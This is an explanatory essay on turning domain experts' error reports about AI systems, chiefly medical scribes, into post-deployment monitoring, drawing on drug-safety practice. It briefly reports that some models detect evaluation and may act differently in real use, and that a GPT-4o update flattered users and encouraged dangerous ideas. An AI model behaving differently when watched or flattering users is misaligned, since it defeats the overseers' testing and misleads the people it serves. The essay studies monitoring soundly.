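# Turning Domain Experts' Error Reports into Post-Deployment Monitoring for AI

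## What expert error reports are and why they get lost

Post-deployment monitoring means watching how an AI system behaves in real use after release. Developers, the organisations that build AI models and products, do part of this with automatic logs and usage statistics. Another part depends on people noticing wrong outputs. Some of them are domain experts, people such as doctors, lawyers and programmers whose training or work lets them recognise errors that a layperson would miss. For example, a lawyer may see that a confident memo rests on an overruled case, or a programmer may see that tidy-looking code will fail when two users save at the same moment. An expert error report is the expert's account of such an error, sent to someone who could act on it. Many errors never lead to a report, and many of the accounts experts give go to people who cannot fix the system.

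AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, are a good example. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined clinicians' comments at a large US hospital system. One complaint was that the scribe gave too little detail on how to taper a drug (lower the dose in steps). Suppose the drug is prednisone, a steroid. After months of treatment the body makes less of its own cortisol, and a patient who stops abruptly can fall seriously ill, so the doctor dictates a schedule with a smaller dose each week. The draft note reduces this to "taper prednisone as discussed". A lay reader would accept the note because the grammar and the drug are right, but the doctor sees at once that the schedule is missing.

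The doctor usually types the schedule in, signs the note and calls the next patient. Dai and colleagues warn that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so an empty feedback box is not evidence that the product is good. The correction protects this patient, but the developer learns nothing from it unless the product stores the edit and somebody looks at it.

The best numbers on where such observations go come from ordinary record software rather than AI. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) asked Swiss physicians whether their electronic medical record had put a patient at risk in the previous four weeks, and 398 described such an incident. Of these, 41.0% had told colleagues, 34.7% had told a supervisor, 32.2% had used a critical incident reporting system, and 25.6% had told the IT department or the vendor. About half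 had used no formal channel, and 17.6% had told nobody. Only about a tenth of the physicians invited completed the survey, so the percentages are rough. Reporting rates for AI errors may also be lower, because a system crash during an anaesthesia handover, one of the Swiss examples, seems more likely to prompt a report than a bad sentence that the doctor can fix in ten seconds.

Reports that do leave the workplace often lack the details that would make them useful. Schwappach and colleagues could not classify 24 of 409 events because the descriptions had too little detail; one read only "medication administration error". For AI systems, the missing detail is often the version. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, that they need the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave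 the rest to free text. Even a conscientious doctor may be unable to supply more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and could not obtain a version identifier for any of them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, staff in many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. An expert who describes the error on a public forum must also remove anything that could identify the patient or client, which may be most of the evidence.

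### The basic terms

The first three definitions below are slightly simplified from those of Longpre and colleagues. The other three terms are standard in drug safety, where regulators have long worked with reports that doctors send voluntarily.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A behaviour or condition of an AI system that allows undesirable effects, whether or not harm has occurred | The scribe tends to drop the steps from tapering schedules |
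| Incident | A real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy | A patient follows the shortened instruction, stops the steroid too fast and needs hospital care |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that could lead to an incident | The scribe drops steps, and tired doctors sign its notes at the end of the day |
| Spontaneous report | A report someone chooses to send, as opposed to data gathered from every use | The doctor writes two lines in the scribe's feedback box |
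| Signal | A pattern in reports strong enough to justify investigation, but not yet proof of a fault | Nine doctors at four clinics describe missing steps within a month of an update |
| Denominator | The number of uses or users needed to turn a count of reports into a rate | All the notes with a tapering schedule that the scribe drafted that month |

The doctor who restores the schedule before signing has found a flaw before it caused an incident. A scheme that accepts only incidents would exclude that report, even though it gives people a chance to learn from the flaw before it does harm.

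Error reports are also hard to compare without a denominator. A hospital can't tell which of two AI scribes is worse from forty reports about one and ten about the other. If the first drafted a million notes and the second fifty thousand, the second has five times as many reports per note. Even that is a rate of reports, not errors, because nobody knows what share of the errors each group of doctors reported. *From model failure to system harm*, on AI safety in healthcare, describes existing post-market studies that count events without reliable denominators, and events in which investigators often cannot isolate the AI's contribution.

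### Why tests before release miss these errors

Developers test the uses they thought of. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, least of all in settings that nobody contemplated during development. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports several errors of this kind. An AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and after one patient talked about a history of cancer, its draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". Fox and colleagues found that after a doctor explicitly took back a treatment, two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. The published lists of scribe errors had no category for this failure, so testers working from them would not have known to look for it.

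A review of a small sample can easily miss a rare error. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted. More than 80% of the notes they assessed had no significant error, while a small number had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If an error occurs once in 2,000 notes, the chance that a sample of 356 contains no case of it is (1 − 1/2000)^356, or about 84%. The same error would occur roughly four times in all 7,545 notes, and about 500 times a month in a product that drafts a million notes a month.

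Repeating a test does not fully settle the matter either, because AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adds that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

Someone then has to grade the AI's answers, which can take domain expertise. In the study *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a language model rewrote psychiatrists' notes in everyday language for patients. The new versions were more fluent and accessible, but they contained five kinds of clinically relevant errors, including misread clinical meaning and mishandled abbreviations. A grader with no psychiatric training might well have preferred them. People responsible for safety also have difficulty recognising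 errors after release. In a survey of 124 hospital quality, risk and safety executives by ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading in the past year, and another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred, according to HIT Consultant.

Some misses are avoidable, though. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through products already on the market and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone. These tests didn't require live patients, so a developer with enough patience could have found many of the failures before release. Expert reports should be used to find the failures that remain after good testing, not as an excuse for thin testing.

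### How experts differ from patients and security researchers

Patients catch errors too, sometimes ones that the doctor has missed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient received a false diagnosis of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result. Another scribe recorded an instruction to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given. Healthwatch produced *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) in response to patients' complaints to its local branches.

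A layperson's complaint usually lacks the right answer, though the patient knows which pills are in the cupboard and what the doctor said. For example, a patient who stops prednisone too quickly can report feeling terrible, but it takes a doctor or pharmacist to connect that with a missing tapering schedule, write down what the schedule should have been, and judge how dangerous the omission was. Those additions provide most of the value of an expert's report.

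A security researcher looks for flaws deliberately, can usually repeat the attack, and sends the developer the steps to reproduce it. One good finding can be enough for a repair. A doctor or lawyer, by contrast, comes across an error in the middle of paid work, can rarely rerun the consultation, and often cannot share the input. A single such report proves little about the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that someone combine reports about the same system over time and act on the result, because one bad experience need not mean a system-level problem, but many similar ones may. The paper contrasts this with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws and typically deal with each report separately.

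Existing reporting channels suit security researchers better than domain experts. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems. The ones Anthropic and Google run, and one of OpenAI's two, accept reports of vulnerabilities, the security profession's word for conditions that may lead to an incident. OpenAI's other form accepts reports of safety incidents. A dropped tapering schedule doesn't fit either category well, because it involves no attacker and has so far caused no harm.

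Anyone can report an error on social media, but the errors that spread are the ones that make good posts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after users began posting examples of its flattery and its encouragement of dangerous ideas. Dai and colleagues call it lucky that this problem was the kind that goes viral. It affected nearly everyone and was often funny. Few people will share a specialist error such as an incomplete steroid schedule.

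### Where expertise misleads

Experts sometimes disagree so much that their ratings are almost unrelated. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a standard quality scale. The correlation between raters was 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Their own experiment, which used AI models as the reviewers, suggests that one cause is differing standards for what counts as an error. When they gave the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors under a strict instruction and then a lenient one, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Similarly, two people who agree on every fact in a note can still disagree about whether a shortened sentence is an error. Agreement is much easier on clear cases. When two clinicians checked separate blind samples of the errors that had survived strict review, one upheld 20 of 21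 and the other 12 of 12.

An expert with sound medical judgment can still misunderstand how the product is meant to work. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 free-text comments from clinicians using a scribe called Hyperscribe, each linked to an internal investigation. An investigation could find that the system was working as designed. For instance, a clinician had expected it to fill in a field automatically, but the field needed a manual trigger. Such a comment may still point to a confusing design, but looking for a fault in the model would waste an engineer's time.

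Experts' competence is also limited to their own field, and they can easily overlook where it ends. The cardiologists could tell that "continue chemotherapy" did not belong in their note, but an oncologist would have to judge whether it was bad advice for that patient. A doctor can recognize a wrong dose without knowing whether the microphone, the transcription or the summary caused it, so a report is more reliable about the error than about its cause.

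Experts also miss errors, especially omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers, and a structured inventory appeared to help them check for missing tables, figures and sections that they might otherwise have overlooked. Fox and colleagues summarise several audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Experts can't report omissions they don't notice, so their spontaneous reports probably under-represent this kind of error.

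### The gaps that NIST recorded

The fullest account of why post-deployment monitoring in general fails comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, by Rao and colleagues, sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. User feedback belongs to the third category, human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the category.

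Participants complained that giving feedback burdens users. People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy answer them. Others do not report problems because the process is too laborious or because they do not know it exists. Participants also thought too little attention was given to the feedback loop between users and the system, including how a team should use recent customer feedback in further training. Rao and colleagues want problems found in use to shape the next round of tests before release.

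Incident sharing was no better. The field has no central body to receive reports, existing databases each apply their own criteria, and participants did not know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to a conventional security hole. They thought current incident monitoring relied heavily on news coverage. A developer may not even know how customers use its model unless the deployer, the organisation using the system, tracks this and tells it. Neither has much incentive to share information, because it is often proprietary and disclosing it can bring legal exposure. Participants were also unsure what should happen after a problem is found, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

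These are practitioners' opinions, taken from workshop notes and published papers. The NIST authors set out to document the gaps rather than design a remedy, and they did not measure how often each problem occurs. Still, the complaints closely match what happens with the tapering error. The doctor has little time to report it, no obvious place to send it and no assurance that anyone will act on it.

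A working system has to take a report through these stages:

1. Scope: decide which AI system and which errors the scheme covers, who may report, and who runs it.
2. Collect: gather reports in the places where experts already work and talk.
3. Structure: turn each account into a record of the product, version, input, output and correct answer.
4. Check: establish whether the error is real and how serious it is.
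5. Combine: group reports of the same flaw and look for signals.
6. Act: get the developer or deployer to fix the flaw or warn users, then confirm that the fix held.
7. Answer the reporter: tell the expert what came of the report.

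## How drug safety turns scattered reports into warnings

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, has relied on reports from doctors for more than half a century. Trials before approval involve too few patients, over too short a time, to reveal every rare or delayed side effect. Around 1960, for example, thousands of women who had taken thalidomide in pregnancy gave birth to children with malformed limbs. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 with a programme through which countries share case reports.

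The databases are now very large. FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, held 32,815,201 reports on 11 March 2026, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Lakhan, 2026). The FDA moved the data to a new platform, AEMS, that day. FAERS has received more than two million reports a year since 2018. VigiBase, the WHO's worldwide database, held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to its published profile, *VigiBase* (2026). The two totals overlap because the US also sends its reports to VigiBase.

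### From a doctor's suspicion to a usable record

Suppose a woman of 58 starts a new migraine drug. Three weeks later her eyes turn yellow and her urine turns dark, and blood tests in hospital show liver injury. Her doctor stops the drug and she recovers within a month. The drug's label doesn't mention liver problems, but the doctor suspects a connection and reports it to the regulator or the manufacturer. US doctors report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on what they learn to the regulator. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (2022), by the FDA's Ball and Dal Pan.

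A valid report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. Initials or an age are enough to identify the patient. The doctor doesn't have to prove that the product caused the reaction. Staff at the company or the regulator then ask for missing details, such as the dose, dates, other medicines and test results, but often don't get them. Lakhan found that 38.5% of reports in FAERS omit the patient's age and 12.4% omit the patient's sex.

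Next, a coder translates the doctor's words into MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, and matches the product's name to an entry in WHODrug, a drug dictionary. "Dark urine" becomes "chromaturia". Without this step, a search for one term would miss every report that used another. Drug names cause the same problem. Lakhan counted reports by the exact spelling of the product name and found 662,612 for Humira, but that count leaves out reports that list the same medicine under its generic name, adalimumab. Coding loses detail, so the doctor's own narrative stays in the record. Ball and Dal Pan note that the narrative often contains valuable information that the coded fields lack.

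The woman's doctor, her pharmacist and the manufacturer may all report the same illness, and a journal may publish it too. So reviewers look for records that match on age, sex, dates, drug and reaction, and merge them. One undetected duplicate matters a lot when a suspected reaction has only five cases worldwide.

The report also needs a grade for seriousness, which depends on the outcome rather than on how bad the patient felt. Death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects all count as serious, as do events that needed treatment to prevent one of these. A violent headache that passes by evening usually doesn't. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* defines an expedited report as one about a reaction that is both serious and not listed on the drug's label. Under US rules, the manufacturer must send it within 15 days. The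 woman's liver injury meets both conditions.

### Judging whether the drug was the cause

Many people fall ill while taking a drug that has nothing to do with their illness. Assessors look at the timing, at what happened when the patient stopped the drug, and at other explanations. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase for the WHO, uses six categories, known as the WHO-UMC system:

| Category | What the assessor needs to find |
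|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; plausible improvement after stopping; a specific, recognised kind of drug effect; return of the event on taking the drug again, if that test was necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; reasonable improvement after stopping; no need for a second exposure |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event; information about stopping may be missing |
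| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper judgement needs more data, or assessors are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it |

The Naranjo scale, which a group in Toronto published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. An unknown answer scores zero. The last column shows the migraine patient's scores, assuming that tests ruled out viral hepatitis and that she took no other medicines.

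| Question | Yes | No | Migraine patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it or receiving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could other causes alone explain the reaction? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
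| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The woman scores 6, so the link is rated probable. It is also probable under the WHO-UMC criteria. If she had also been taking large doses of paracetamol, which can damage the liver, the question about other causes would score −1 instead of +2, and her total would fall to 3, which means possible.

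The scores look more objective than they are. An assessor who knows only that the event followed the drug gets a score of 2 and calls the link "possible". Under the WHO-UMC system, the assessor would more sensibly call the report "conditional" or "unassessable". Ball and Dal Pan write that companies and the FDA still rely mainly on expert judgement to assess reports. FDA researchers had some success with software that picks out reports with enough information to assess, but less with software for other parts of the causal judgement. Those results date from 2022 or earlier, before the current generation of language models.

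### From case reports to a warning

One probable case rarely changes a label. Reviewers write a case definition, for example liver injury within eight weeks of starting the drug with no viral hepatitis, and look for other reports that fit it. They also check whether liver injury makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports (disproportionality analysis), and whether trials or laboratory work also suggest a link. If the evidence supports one, they have a signal and may ask for a study using patient records, which show how many people took the drug. The FDA posts potential signals of serious risk every quarter. The migraine drug might get a liver warning and advice to run blood tests, or, with enough severe cases, be withdrawn from the market.

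Counts of drug reports also need a denominator, such as the number of people taking the drug. Prednisone appears in 482,820 FAERS reports in Lakhan's analysis, but doctors prescribe it widely, and some of those reports may mention it only because the patient was taking it alongside the suspected drug.

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, is an example of a signal caught early. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. By 7 July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had 15 reports of infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and officials calculated that chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose. But they knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The trials before approval had also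 hinted at the problem. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies confirmed the risk.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, reached the US market in May 1999. A trial published the following year raised concern about heart attacks, but the manufacturer didn't withdraw the drug until 30 September 2004, after another trial provided decisive evidence. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting this risk because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. A doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller, and no number of reports could easily have distinguished the extra heart attacks from those that would have happened anyway.

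Catching a signal early doesn't guarantee prompt action either. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, went on sale in the US in 1993. By April 1996, the FDA had reports of 57 patients with a dangerous heart rhythm or the electrical change that precedes it. The agency strengthened the warnings several times, but doctors kept prescribing the drug to patients who should not have had it. By the end of 1999, the FDA had 341 reports of heart-rhythm problems, including 80 deaths. General US sales ended in July 2000.

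### How far a model resembles a drug

The tablet a patient takes in Lisbon next year will be chemically the same as the one the woman took, so regulators can pool reports across countries and years. Vaccines and other biological products vary more, so reporters are supposed to give a batch number. An AI model can change overnight without the doctor knowing. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, warn that frequent updates can make an algorithm differ from the version originally tested, and that regulators' databases link to versions inconsistently. Nine reports of missing tapering steps might therefore describe one flaw in one version of an AI scribe, or different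 flaws in three versions, so AI reports need to include the version.

A drug also comes with a list of known effects, and the rule for expedited reports depends on that list. A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer may warn that it can make mistakes, but that warning is too broad to help anyone decide which reports to read first. This is less of a problem for a narrow product such as an AI scribe, whose maker could publish a list of known failures and prioritize serious reports that don't match it. However, cases where scribes recorded treatments that doctors had already retracted show how incomplete such lists can be.

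*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of a list as a reason to copy drug safety, because FAERS lets the FDA watch for risks without specifying them in advance. This is right about collecting reports, since the woman's doctor could report a liver injury that nobody had predicted. But sorting the reports depends on the drug regulator's label, and a model's developer would need a substitute for it.

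Developers can repeat an event more safely with AI than doctors can with drugs. Doctors seldom give a patient a drug again after it has injured her liver, so the most informative questions on the Naranjo scale usually go unanswered. A developer with the original recording can run it through the scribe fifty times at no risk to anyone. If the tapering steps are missing from twelve of the runs, the developer has confirmed the error and has a rough idea of how often it recurs on that input. Another fifty runs on the previous version would show whether the update made it worse. Running the microphone, transcription and summary stages separately could also show where the steps disappeared, which the doctor couldn't have known. These tests are possible only if someone has kept the recording and the previous version. Privacy rules may require the clinic to delete the recording, and the developer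 may have retired the previous version.

A drug assessor also has to judge whether the drug caused an illness, whereas a doctor using a scribe can compare the draft with what she said, so there is usually little doubt that the scribe made the error. If a patient is harmed, it is harder to tell whether the error was responsible, because a doctor signed the note, a pharmacist may have read it, and the patient may have misunderstood the instructions anyway. An AI reporting scheme should therefore grade the error and its part in any harm separately. Otherwise a well-documented error may be marked "possible" merely because nobody can tell whether it hurt the patient.

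The lesson of rofecoxib applies almost unchanged to AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, since it left a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. No doctor looking at one patient could have reported this. Nor could a doctor tell from one note that an AI scribe had begun to leave out slightly more of the ordinary details that scribes leave out anyway.

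### What reports on AI medical devices contain

Gailmard and colleagues recommend reporting AI failures through existing systems where possible, including the FDA's system for medical devices. The FDA already collects such reports in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred. Most AI scribes aren't covered, because US regulators generally don't treat note-taking software as a medical device.

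Researchers' counts of AI device reports differ because they start from different lists of devices. Ong and colleagues found that most regulators' databases don't mark which products use AI, so anyone counting has to match names and product codes. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025.

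Most AI devices have no reports. The 489 events concerned 36 devices, or 5.2% of the sample. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices. Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports. The two with the most reports were a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, but Babic and colleagues caution that these two may simply have unusually diligent manufacturers. A system for monitoring heart patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

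Probably only a minority of reports describe an error of the algorithm itself, though the records are too poor to say how large a minority. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports. AI potentially contributed to the event in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could be well above a quarter, because some of those 148 may also involve AI, or below it, because "potentially" is a weak standard. Reuters found at least 115 reports, about 8% of its total, that mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That measure is narrower, because a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know that software produced it.

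Reports on AI devices are also less complete than those on other devices. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of these reports lacked the date of the event, compared with 21.9% for devices in general, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7%. None of the 943 reports gave the location, which matters because an algorithm that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

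Even when a report's event type is filled in, it can mislead. The two reports classed as deaths both involved users of the glucose meter, but neither the families nor the company linked the deaths to the device. Another report, classed as an injury, involved a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer later traced the mistake to a human analyst. Some of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" came from user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

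Reports of problems with a surgical navigation system called TruDi rose sharply after its maker added AI in 2021, but the rise doesn't prove that the AI was the cause. In its roughly three years on the market without AI, the system had seven reported malfunctions and one reported injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were hurt, according to Tuoi Tre News. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Its present owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use", and the FDA warns that such reports can't establish blame. More surgeons may also have been using the system, or news of the AI may have made them more likely to report problems. Still, a jump this large after an update should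 count as a signal. Someone should have compared the versions under the same conditions and counted the operations done with each.

Reports about Medtronic's implanted heart monitors received something closer to a proper check. At least 16 alleged that the AI had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed one and that problems displaying data explained some of the others. Nobody could have reviewed a drug reaction this way. But Medtronic was judging its own product, and it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

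Recalls offer a rough test of whether reports give warning. Ren and colleagues found no matching record for 22 of 43 recalled devices in either MAUDE or the European safety notices they searched. They may have missed some matches because product names differed, and manufacturers can find faults through their own tests. Even so, a regulator relying on those two sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

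Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update on significant changes to training data, the conditions in which the device is used, and its performance, including checks that similar patients get similar results. Doctors would still report the individual errors they notice. The updates could help the regulator find problems, like the miscalibrated 80%, that no doctor can see from one patient.

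## Choosing who runs the system and what must be reported

A doctor who suspects that a drug harmed a patient can write to the manufacturer or the regulator, and both employ people to read the report. Most AI products have no such arrangement, so somebody has to take on the job and decide which kinds of errors people should report.

### What a reporting scheme has to do

Dai and colleagues call the organisation that runs a reporting scheme its administrator. The administrator first decides which system the reports will be about and who may send them. For an AI scribe, the reporters could be only the doctors who use it, or also the nurses and patients who read its notes. Aggregated individual reporting, as Dai and colleagues define it, then has three parts:

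1. Individual reporting: people who use the system, or whom it affects, report specific experiences with it.
2. Aggregation for evaluation: the administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. Evaluation-conditional action: certain results lead the administrator to act.

Designers of a reporting system can easily forget to decide what action the reports will trigger. A hospital could set a rule in advance that five confirmed reports of the same AI scribe error within 30 days will lead to a warning to all its doctors and a formal request to the vendor. Without such a rule, the fifth report may get only the same polite reply as the first. The rule can also be a statistical test. Dai and colleagues describe one for detecting discrimination in a bank's loan decisions, which runs as reports arrive and limits the chance of a false alarm.

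The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a database of complaints, which it handles one at a time. If a customer complains that a bank charged a fee twice, the bureau passes the complaint to the bank, and the bank must respond. Most people who report AI errors can't expect an answer. But the bureau handles the four-hundredth complaint about that fee the same way as the first. Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, so the data could support more than individual replies. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. This is weak evidence that there has been none, since regulators don't always announce what prompted an investigation.

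They contrast it with VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, whose staff look for patterns across reports and caught the problem with RotaShield. Early in the covid vaccination campaign, doctors noticed myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart, in people they had vaccinated. Later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk was mostly in younger men, which no single clinic could have established. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

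A scheme for AI errors needs to do what both these systems do. The doctor who reports a missing tapering schedule should hear back, and somebody should notice that the last eight such reports all came from rheumatology clinics. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all three parts.

### The developer, the deployer or an outside body

The developer has the most information about the system. It knows when it released each update, can gather more data to check a report, and can repair the model or restore the previous version. Its automatic monitors, however, miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors may do worse at catching a fluent note with missing doses, because no software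 has visibly failed.

A developer that runs its own scheme is judging its own product. Dai and colleagues warn that it may ignore the findings, keep them private, or unintentionally set the scope too narrowly. Wei and Heim (2026) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that some developers don't give users a way to report harm. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers also have difficulty observing incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer may never learn that a hospital is running such a model on its own servers.

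A deployer such as a hospital is closer to the error. It can compare the scribe's draft with the version the doctor signed, call the doctor, and perhaps find out what happened to the patient. It usually can't repair the model, but it can tell doctors to type tapering schedules by hand, switch the scribe off in one clinic, or press the vendor for a fix. The vendor has some reason to listen because the hospital is a paying customer.

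The hospital's main weakness is that it sees too few cases. If an error occurs once in 2,000 notes, a hospital that drafts 5,000 notes a month with the scribe will have two or three cases a month. If doctors report one in ten, the hospital receives a report about every four months, and each one looks like a fluke. Forty such hospitals would together receive about ten a month. The hospital may also be reluctant to keep a file of errors in notes that its own doctors signed. Wei and Heim describe firms that keep fewer records because they fear that lawyers will use them in court.

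An outside body, such as a regulator, a university, a charity or a medical society, could pool the reports of all forty hospitals and compare rival products. But it starts with little beyond the reports. It may not know that the vendor has changed the model, and it can't reverse the change. It can only apply outside pressure, through the press, the courts or the law.

This pressure sometimes works. FairFare, a project that gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation, according to Dai and colleagues. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had a less clear result when it asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for those videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded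 publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

Outside projects also run out of money. Many depend on foundations, and some disappear, as the browser extension UberCheats did. FairFare grew out of an earlier project, DriversSeat, and Dai and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had used the data from that period. Closure matters more for error reporting than for a one-off study, because a scheme that closes after two years can't show whether a fix still worked in the third year.

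A government body has steadier funding, but it matters whether it can also punish people. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few were intended both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them. The two aims need opposite designs, since people who fear a fine keep quiet. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and they may have a reason not to look hard for incidents, because many reports can make them look bad.

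The Federal Aviation Administration regulates US airlines, but it gave its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over them. Pilots and other staff have sent in more than two million reports since 1975. A trusted operator is evidently not enough to ensure that companies take part, though. The railway regulator also chose NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

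Wei and Heim suspect that reporting in AI may turn out as it did on the railways. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the aviation schemes also relied on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. These are good reasons to doubt that developers would report on themselves, but they apply less to doctors and lawyers, who don't work for the developer and already belong to professional bodies that could run a scheme or vouch for one. The developer's cooperation becomes essential later, when someone has to reproduce and fix the error.

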